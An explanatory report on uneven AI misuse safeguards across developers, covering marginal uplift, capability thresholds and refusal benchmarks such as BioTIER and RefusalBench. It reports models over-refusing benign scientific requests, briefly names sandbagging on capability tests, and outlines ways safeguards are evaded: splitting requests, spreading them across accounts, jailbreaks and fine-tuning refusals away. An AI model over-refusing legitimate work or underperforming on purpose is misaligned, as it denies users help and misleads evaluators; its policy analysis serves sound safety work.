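# Capability differences as an explanation for uneven AI misuse safeguards

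## What misuse safeguards and marginal uplift are

Misuse safeguards are measures AI companies take that are meant to stop people from using their models to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for signs of abuse, and limiting who may use the model. Safeguards are difficult to get right because much of the knowledge that could be misused also has good uses. A model's knowledge of how viruses work can help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus more harmful.

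Developers sell broadly similar products, mostly chat assistants and programming agents, but some protect their models with several layers of safeguards and others with few. Commercial incentives might explain the difference, because safeguards cost money, irritate paying customers, and mostly protect people who are not customers. Another possible explanation is capability. A weaker model adds little to what an attacker could already do, so it may need little protection. The variation in safeguards alone can't show which explanation is right, because a weak model with light safeguards fits both.

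### The layers of protection

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates model-level safeguards, which change the model's parameters (the learned numbers, or "weights", that determine its behaviour), from system-level safeguards, which sit in the software around the model. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

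Refusal training is the main model-level safeguard. Developers train the model further (fine-tune it) on examples of dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes the model's behavior but leaves the information it has learned largely intact, so a cleverly worded prompt, called a "jailbreak", can sometimes still extract it. Some developers also filter the data before the initial training, removing material such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. This filtering removes some useful biology too, and a model may still infer the missing information from harmless sources.

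A classifier is a system-level safeguard, a separate model that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and estimates how likely it is to contain something harmful. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, still describes on its policy page its October 2024 design, in which the classifier updates its estimate as each piece of the answer appears. Attackers can try to get past classifiers by splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions or by spreading the questions over several accounts. Classifiers also block many legitimate scientific requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

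Account monitoring partly addresses the first of those problems because it looks at a user's behaviour over time. In Anthropic's design, a small model scans conversations after they have happened and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. When this turns up a new jailbreak, staff patch the defences. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, since the developer has to keep conversations in order to search them.

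The last layer is vetted access, in which the developer checks who a user is, and perhaps where they work, before allowing certain kinds of help. Someone with a stolen identity can pass the check, and it shuts out honest users who would rather stay anonymous.

Developers stack these layers because each one misses some dangerous requests. Stacking helps less when the layers miss the same requests. Suppose refusal training blocks nine dangerous requests in ten, and a classifier catches nine in ten of the rest. One request in a hundred then succeeds. But if every request that gets past refusal training also gets past the classifier, the second layer adds nothing and one in ten succeeds.

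Most of the safeguards stop applying when a developer publishes the weights, because classifiers, monitoring and identity checks run on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but a malicious user will leave it off. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can undo it by fine-tuning the model. "Unlearning", in which a developer tries to delete specific knowledge from a finished model, is also fragile, and the Forum warns that modest effort may bring the knowledge back. Data filtering should last better, since there is nothing in the weights to recover, but a determined user can supply the missing virology by further training. The developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare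 and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, beyond anyone's oversight.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic offers it to all users. Mythos is for organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity that apply for access and pass a check.

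According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, when Fable's safeguards flag a question, an older and less capable model usually answers it: Claude Opus 5 for biology and Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them.

A model's safeguards can also change while the model itself stays the same. The first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set Fable's safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it loosened them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, but that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology was still blocked.

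This matters when comparing developers, because a test of what users can get out of a product measures its capability and its safeguards together. Anthropic's results table avoids this problem by reporting cybersecurity and protein-design scores only for Mythos 5.2. Fable and Mythos score almost the same on a general test of scientific research, 74.6% and 75.3%, where the table includes both versions.

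Sending a flagged biology question to a weaker fallback model makes sense only if that model's answer is less dangerous, whether because the model knows less or because its own safeguards suffice. The first reason is the capability explanation applied within a single company. Assessing it requires a way to estimate how much danger a given model adds.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using a model. Nobody can measure it directly, because asking volunteers to try to build a bioweapon, for example, would be illegal and dangerous. Researchers instead run uplift studies on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical. They give one group the model and another group something else, often just the internet, and compare how the groups do. The results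 are informative only to the extent that the harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

Marginal uplift is uplift measured against a stated baseline, which is whatever the model is being compared with. It equals *p*(with the model) − *p*(with the baseline), where *p* is the chance of success. Choosing a different baseline can completely change the result.

In an example with invented figures, someone with no laboratory training has a month to grow a pure culture of a harmless bacterium. With textbooks but no AI or internet, the person succeeds 5% of the time. A search engine raises that to 10%. The success rate is 25% with the best AI model already on the market and 28% with a newly released model.

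| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Marginal uplift of the new model (28%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, textbooks only | 5% | 23 points |
| Search engine | 10% | 18 points |
| Best model already available | 25% | 3 points |

The new model's uplift is therefore large or trivial, depending on the row. A weaker model might get the same person to 20%. That is 10 points of uplift over a search engine but none over the best available model, because the person would do better to use the best model instead. Much of the case for lighter safeguards on weaker models relies on the comparison with the best model, which assumes that the best model would answer.

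Developers have not agreed on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* shows that in May 2025 OpenAI was comparing its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. If the baseline moves with each release, ten models in a row can each add 3 points over the one before without any single release looking alarming, even though our amateur has gone from 10% to 40%. Fixing the baseline to a year avoids this, but then each new model is compared with older resources than attackers now have. The Forum leaves open which kind of baseline to use.

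### Novices and experts

Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. Novice uplift is help for people with little or no relevant training, typically in reproducing an existing threat. Expert uplift is help for people who could do much of the work unaided, such as a biologist with a doctorate who wants to design something new or more dangerous. A model can provide a lot of novice uplift but hardly any expert uplift. For example, an explanation of why a cell culture keeps dying may get a beginner past the problem but add nothing to what a professional already knows.

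The Forum found that the novice case was the only one all its member firms agreed was important, though several also had thresholds for experts. Novices matter because there are far more of them, so a little help to each could add up, and experts matter because they start much closer to a working weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which group current AI mainly helps. Either kind of attacker needs more than advice. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

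### Safeguards that depend on capability

Several developers have built these ideas into written safety policies. The basic device is the if-then commitment, which requires the developer to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. The developer tests a model, usually before release, and compares the results with its thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Nine of them, all but Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, set capability thresholds.

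The Forum gives a practical reason for setting thresholds by capability, even though the real concern is risk. A threshold stated as a probability of catastrophe would address that concern more directly, but nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is too weak a guide to what the model can do with a pathogen. Capability is easier to assess than the probability of catastrophe and more informative about risk than computing power.

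Some unevenness is therefore deliberate. A developer that follows such a policy will protect its strongest models more heavily than its weaker ones, and a developer whose best model falls below the threshold does not have to add the extra safeguards. A difference in safeguards between two companies does not prove that either has been careless. It would be suspicious only if their models were also found to be about equally dangerous.

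Three labels come up constantly in this area:

- AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise.
- High is OpenAI's name for a level of capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.
- A Critical Capability Level is Google DeepMind's name for a level at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

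ASL-3 is a package of protections, whereas the other two describe what a model can do. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds. A developer may also rate one model differently in different fields. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, another of the three, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and later said that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for a newer model.

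In these announcements, the common phrase "could not rule out" often means that the developer switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the model crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic (2026), explaining its rewritten policy, says that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished.

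## How widely misuse safeguards differ between developers

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Massachusetts, compared developers' safeguards in the spring and summer of 2026 by sending the same dangerous requests to 52 models from ten developers and counting the refusals. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report refusal rates from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two smaller tests from the same year also showed very wide gaps, though some of the models ranked in a different order.

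### How BioTIER works

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand, and a prompt went into the test only if reviewers agreed on it over three rounds. Of the 542, 249 concern what SecureBio considers the most dangerous knowledge in biology, such as how to get an order past DNA-synthesis companies' checks. Another 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, such as general methods for engineering viruses. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse all 398 of these prompts from ordinary users, but would let verified scientists have answers to the 149.

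The other 144 prompts are harmless, and a model should answer them. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. Sixty of these prompts are deliberately borderline, on subjects like the history of bioweapons programmes, to test whether a model can distinguish harmless requests about risky topics from requests that are themselves risky.

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message, with no attempt to trick the model. If the developer's filter blocked the exchange, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three small models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voted on whether the reply contained the specific thing the user had asked for. A requested protocol counted as an answer even if it came with a warning, and general background in its place counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed in about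 96% of cases.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a reply was blank but the reasoning was available, the judges graded the reasoning. A blank reply with no reasoning counted as a refusal.

### The range of scores

The table gives each developer's highest-scoring model or models, using the first test of each model.

| Developer | Model | Dangerous prompts refused |
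|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | 76.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 397B, Qwen3.7 Max | 30–33% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 | under 30% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | under 30% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | under 30% |
| Mistral | Large 3, Medium 3.1, Medium 3.5 | 9.1–10.2% |

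Using only each developer's best model overstates how well some developers do. Anthropic's models, for example, score as low as 28.1%. Meta's score may instead understate its current safeguards, because SecureBio tested only one Meta model, from 2024, which is weak evidence about what Meta offers now. The low score of Mistral, the French developer, is harder to explain this way, since all three of its models scored about 10%. Two of those are from its mid-sized line rather than its largest.

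The best open-weight model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at 47.1%. Even that figure overstates the protection, since users can fine-tune the refusals away.

Every model refused in at least seven of the ten runs on only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Twelve prompts on a single theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, were at the other extreme. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them, and 36 of the 52 models answered all twelve. This gap is common across the industry, including among the strictest developers.

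Marshall and colleagues also found that the models differ mostly in how much they refuse, rather than in what they refuse. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The models' overall tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation between them. A second pattern, which accounted for another 10%, separated models that refuse mainly practical requests from models that also refuse conceptual ones. Anthropic's models also refuse conceptual requests, while recent models from OpenAI and Google tend to refuse mainly practical ones.

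The models differed much less on the harmless prompts. Most answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 78.7%. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 of the harmless prompts, including 23 of the 60 borderline ones and about one in eight of the rest.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

BioTIER's judges did not check the quality of the answers, so a confident answer full of mistakes counts the same as a correct one. Marshall and colleagues therefore call the score an upper limit on access to information and do not treat it as a measure of uplift. This is a serious omission for the capability explanation, because Mistral's models answer about nine dangerous prompts in ten, but the score doesn't measure how many of those answers would help anyone.

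The test also does not measure how well models resist deliberate circumvention. The researchers used no jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. A model with a 95% refusal rate might hold up well against a determined attacker or give way after a few tries, and its score would not show which. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists testing jailbreaks and grading answers among its planned additions.

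BioTIER also doesn't measure account monitoring, because it sends isolated messages. A developer that answers a worrying question and then closes the account gets the same score as one that doesn't monitor accounts at all. The scores therefore probably understate the protection on some closed models.

The score also depends on which prompts SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. More than a third of these are in the dual-use group, which SecureBio would open to verified scientists. A developer that decided in good faith to answer general questions about virus engineering would lose up to 37 points. That could explain much of the gap between, for example, 96% and 60%, but not a score of 10%, which a model gets only if it also answers most of the prompts in the worst category.

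Finally, each score reflects how a model behaved when it was tested. SecureBio ran the first tests between 6 April and 24 June 2026. When it retested four models on 2 July, three of their scores had changed by 12 points or more. The 52 models do not include Claude Fable 5 or anything released later. SecureBio has since opened a public tracker, which it plans to update as new models appear. It also has a dashboard that reports safeguard measures such as BioTIER alongside biological capability scores.

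### RefusalBench

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company interested in using language models to run protein-design software, where a single refusal can halt an automated job. For *RefusalBench*, they gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in May 2026. The requests came in groups of three, each setting essentially the same task for a different protein. The benign request names an ordinary human protein, the borderline request names a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use request names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. A separate set of 15 requests has an openly harmful aim, and any well-protected model should refuse them.

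Overall refusal rates on the 141 requests ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a spread even wider than BioTIER's. The next table compares models that appear in both tests.

| Model | BioTIER: dangerous | RefusalBench: openly harmful | RefusalBench: dual-use | RefusalBench: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
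| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | under 30% | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | under 30% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 9–10% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Kimi aside, the top and bottom of the ranking are similar on both tests. Anthropic's models refuse nearly everything dangerous, and Mistral Large 3 refused just one of 75 attempts to get openly harmful help. The order in the middle is less clear. Grok 4.20 is 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on BioTIER, but GPT-5.5 has the higher overall refusal rate on RefusalBench, 65.8% against 46.3%. Much of that lead comes from benign requests, more than half of which GPT-5.5 refused. Because refusing benign requests raises the overall rate, Weidener and colleagues also subtract the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal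 rate. On this measure, known as Youden's J, a perfect model would score 1 and a model that refused at random would score 0. Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the openly harmful requests and only 17% of the dual-use ones. This gap is easier to defend than it looks, because the dual-use requests have a plausible scientific purpose. One is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote. Gemini also left out some of the substance when answering 64.3% of the dual-use requests, and RefusalBench does not count these partial answers as refusals. BioTIER's judges would have counted the ones that left out what the user wanted.

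Differences between individual developers explained far more of the spread in refusals than national origin, which explained little. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian developers, though with so few models they could easily have missed one. After adjusting for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the rest (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 78).

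Applied Scientific Intelligence also keeps a live *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which now includes three newer models. Their overall refusal rates are 83% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for MiniMax M3 and 7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Two of the three AI judges had changed since the earlier figures, so small differences from those figures mean little, but the 76-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron 3 Ultra is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

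### Why Kimi K2.6 looks both permissive and strict

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest overall refusal rate of any model on RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues describe its behaviour as blanket refusal and give no cause. But SecureBio's figures imply that it answered about 324 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts in at least four runs out of ten.

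Subject matter seems unlikely to explain Kimi's different results on the two benchmarks, even though RefusalBench consists entirely of protein-design work and BioTIER covers all of biology. Kimi answered roughly 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so it can't have refused more than about half of the six on protein engineering. Those six are about principles, so Kimi might still be more likely to refuse actual design tasks. But it would be strange for a model to answer four in five dangerous prompts, including some about engineering toxins, and refuse to design a binder for an ordinary human protein.

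Differences in scoring could account for part of the gap. On the 15 openly harmful requests, RefusalBench treats a blank reply as a refusal, whereas SecureBio's judges read the reasoning behind it. A model that used up its allotted text on reasoning before answering would look strict on RefusalBench and permissive on SecureBio's test. This explanation is weaker for the main 141 requests, where the judges had a separate label for replies that were empty for reasons unrelated to safety and gave it to fewer than 1% of Kimi's dual-use replies.

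A filter between the researchers and the model seems more likely. Any company can host an open-weight model and add its own filter. Weidener and colleagues reached some of their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other hosts, and they count a reply removed by a filter as a refusal. A crude filter that reacted to protein design in general would produce similarly high refusal rates on benign and dual-use requests, as they found (91.5% and 95.3%). SecureBio would also have counted such blocks as refusals, so this explanation holds only if its requests took a different route or the filter was gone by 8 June, when it tested the model. Sending the same prompts to several hosts on the same day would show whether a filter was responsible.

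Until someone does that, BioTIER is the better guide to what Kimi K2.6 will tell an attacker, because a filter at one host doesn't stop someone who uses another host or downloads the model. Even taken at face value, the RefusalBench result shows almost no ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, with a Youden's J of 0.038.

### Hazards hidden in the data

Both tests state the danger in words. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents, which are models that work through a task with documents and software tools, 46 jobs with a hazard hidden in the files. In one, a user wants help producing a protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by inspecting the attached sequence. Another 61 jobs came from published research and often contained alarming words. In one of these, the user asks for molecules that bind to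 a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.

The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and agent software, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates on the hidden hazards ranged from 1% to 62%, a large spread even among four of the biggest American developers. Anthropic's Opus models were again the strictest, but they missed well over a third of the hazards, after refusing about 95% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. They also refused legitimate jobs most often, and nearly every combination refused legitimate jobs at a higher rate than hidden hazards. Across the 16 combinations, the two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards reacted mainly to the wording of a request.

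BioSecBench-Refusal also recorded whether the model or the developer's filter refused each request, and it was usually the filter. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate jobs, while the model itself declined only 4%. On RefusalBench, Anthropic's refusals of openly harmful requests were all filter blocks. The strictest developers therefore owe much of their lead to the software around the model. BioSecBench-Refusal includes no models from Mistral, DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it provides no evidence about the most permissive developers.

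### Company-wide grades

Ratings of whole companies also put Anthropic at the top and Mistral at the bottom. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. They used the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is a fail. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The last three received an F.

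These grades are based on 37 indicators, and only a few bear directly on misuse safeguards, such as rewards for people who report weaknesses and protection against users fine-tuning the safeguards away. Others cover whistleblower policies, military contracts, user privacy and positions on regulation. A developer's grade can therefore be a poor guide to its misuse safeguards. For example, the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI seventh out of nine companies, partly because the reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team, even though xAI's best model refused more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than any model from OpenAI or Google in the first round of tests.

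## The argument that lighter safeguards on weaker models are proportionate

Mistral's models answer about nine in ten of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Whether that is careless depends on how much the answers would help an attacker, and a weak model's answers may help very little. On this view, a developer whose model is much less capable than the best ones is right to use lighter safeguards.

According to this argument, safeguards block legitimate research, take up engineers' time and intrude on users' privacy, and the harm they prevent is what justifies these drawbacks. People can do less harm with a weaker model, so its safeguards prevent less. The best level of protection therefore rises with capability, and a developer that puts a frontier model's safeguards on a weak model inconveniences honest users while making hardly anyone safer.

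Someone can hold this view while being very worried about biological weapons and wanting strict safeguards on the strongest models. OpenAI applied the argument to its own models in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it had so far been confident that its models were safe to release because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. It expected that to change soon, and most of the document is about the safeguards it would then need.

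### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for the harm that a model makes possible. For any one kind of attack,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm that each success does. To find the harm that AI adds, they calculate this with the model, subtract the baseline figure without it, and add up the differences over all kinds of attack. A model could increase any of the three numbers. It might draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, make each attempt more likely to work, or make a successful attack deadlier. If it changes only the chance of success, the added harm is *N* × *h* × the marginal uplift.

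The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, which gives 200 expected deaths a year. A frontier model with no safeguards raises the success rate to 0.5%, an average of one successful attack every ten years. Expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year, so the model adds 800. A weaker model raises the success rate to only 0.15%, which adds 100 expected deaths a year.

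Safeguards that block 90% of the attempts to use each model would leave the blocked attackers no better off than they would be without AI. They would avert 720 expected deaths a year on the frontier model, eight times the 90 they would avert on the weaker one.

Ninety lives a year are still worth saving, so the example does not justify leaving the weaker model without safeguards. How strict those safeguards should be depends on how much harm they do. To extend the invented example, suppose safeguards also cause some deaths by slowing medical research, and stricter ones cause more.

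| Attempts blocked | Lives lost to slower research | Net lives saved, frontier model | Net lives saved, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 390 | 40 |
| 90% | 60 | 660 | 30 |
| 99% | 120 | 672 | −21 |

On these figures, the frontier model should have the strictest safeguards and the weaker model the lightest. The strictest safeguards on the weaker model would cause more deaths than they prevented.

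The argument assumes that blocking a question hinders researchers equally whichever model they are using. If the weaker model is also eight times less useful to researchers, its safeguards hinder them an eighth as much, and the strictest safeguards are best for it too. So the argument works only if danger falls faster than the burden of safeguards as models get weaker. That is plausible for some burdens. Building a classifier probably takes about as much work for a weak model as for a strong one. And a model can be good enough to help a nursing student revise while being hopeless at explaining how to keep a virus alive in culture. But for dual-use virology, danger and usefulness probably fall together, because they come from largely the same knowledge.

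Danger may also fall quickly as capability falls, because an attack usually takes a series of steps that all have to work. Anterola and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for the separate steps. Over ten steps, an attacker with a 90% chance at each will finish 35% of the time, but one with a 70% chance at each will finish only 3% of the time. Some of the cyber results they collect fit this pattern. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten tries. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished six times out of ten. A model can therefore have much of the skill needed for an attack and still add little danger by itself. This is less reassuring if the attacker can do the missing steps without help.

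Nobody can yet put real numbers into the formula for biology. Anterola and colleagues worked through a cyber case with values they call illustrative, and concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any figure. The argument may be right that protection should rise with capability, but a developer can't use it to work out how much lighter the safeguards on a particular model should be.

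### Marginal risk in company policies

The practice of judging a model by the risk it adds draws heavily on the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Zhang cites them in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), defining marginal risk as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach.

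Companies have since written this reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six companies' policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including other developers' open-weight models.

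OpenAI's clause is unusually specific, and it covers dangerous models. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm this rigorously, and the overall risk of severe harm must not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

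The argument behind OpenAI's clause differs from the one about weak models, although both are called marginal risk arguments. A weak model adds little risk because it can't do much, while a strong model adds little under the clause because an equally strong one is already available with weaker safeguards.

Williams and colleagues see the clause's appeal, since a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. They compare this to virus research, where people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. But they doubt that a developer could establish the facts about competitors' models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it knew far more about that model than about anyone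 else's. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so a competitor's model may look less protected than it is.

They also worry that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. They point out that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a rival had killed more people.

These objections apply much less to the claim that a weak model needs less protection. A developer can test its own model without knowing what safeguards its competitors have, though it still needs something to compare the results with.

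### Judging a new model by an older one

The easiest way to assess a new model is to compare it with one that has already had a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer has already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new model is safe too. According to the Forum, this is usually enough to show that a model below the frontier has not reached a capability threshold. The developer can then skip slower tests, such as having novices act out part of an attack with and without the model's help.

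Being weaker than an older model is evidence that a new model is safe without safeguards only if the older model was safe without them. Suppose a developer fully assessed two models. It released the first, which scored 40 on a biology benchmark, without special protection, and the second, which scored 70, behind strict classifiers. A new model that scores 35 is probably safe without special protection, because it is weaker than the first model. A new model that scores 55 is weaker than the second, but that doesn't show it is safe without classifiers, because the second model needed them to be safe to release. The model that scores 55 therefore needs a fuller assessment or strict classifiers of its own.

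The choice of comparison model matters more now than it did in early 2025, because the leading models also have some of the strongest safeguards. To justify lighter safeguards, a developer has to show that its model is weaker than one that was safe to release without strong safeguards, not just weaker than Claude Fable 5.2, or show directly that its model lacks the dangerous skills.

OpenAI reasons the same way about its own models. If it has found that a model does not reach its High capability threshold, smaller models distilled from it (trained on its outputs) ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think capability has increased significantly.

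A low score can also be misleading because the model may have refused the questions or deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may also have improved in one dangerous area while its general scores stayed flat. Small score differences become harder to interpret as a model nears a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers run and score the same benchmarks in different ways, which makes comparisons between companies' models less reliable than comparisons within one company.

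### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It would not be able to filter or monitor the models' use once people had downloaded them, so the decision depended heavily on the most harmful things the models could do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to measure how much help an attacker could get from the model, regardless of what the released version would refuse. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and rewarded it for doing the tasks well. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which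 are hacking exercises with a hidden target.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach that level even when fine-tuned with the company's own training tools, which are among the best in the field. OpenAI also thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, because another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of its evaluations.

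The finding about High capability is a stronger defence than the comparison with other open-weight models, because it would hold even if no other open-weight model existed. Taken alone, the comparison would also justify publishing a dangerous model if someone else had already published an equally dangerous one.

Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High, but the margin was small. Zhang reports that on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind o3, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that the release might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models. With so small a gap, the comparison is reassuring only if OpenAI was right that o3 was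 below High. If it was wrong about o3, it was probably wrong about gpt-oss too, and it can't recall the weights it has released.

### Guidance for developers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also adopted the marginal view, at least in draft. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out voluntary guidelines for general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. The draft covers only the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, and developers can meet its objectives in ways they consider proportionate to the risk. One reason it gives for caution about capability tests is that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency also revised the draft so that developers of open models could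 apply it proportionally.

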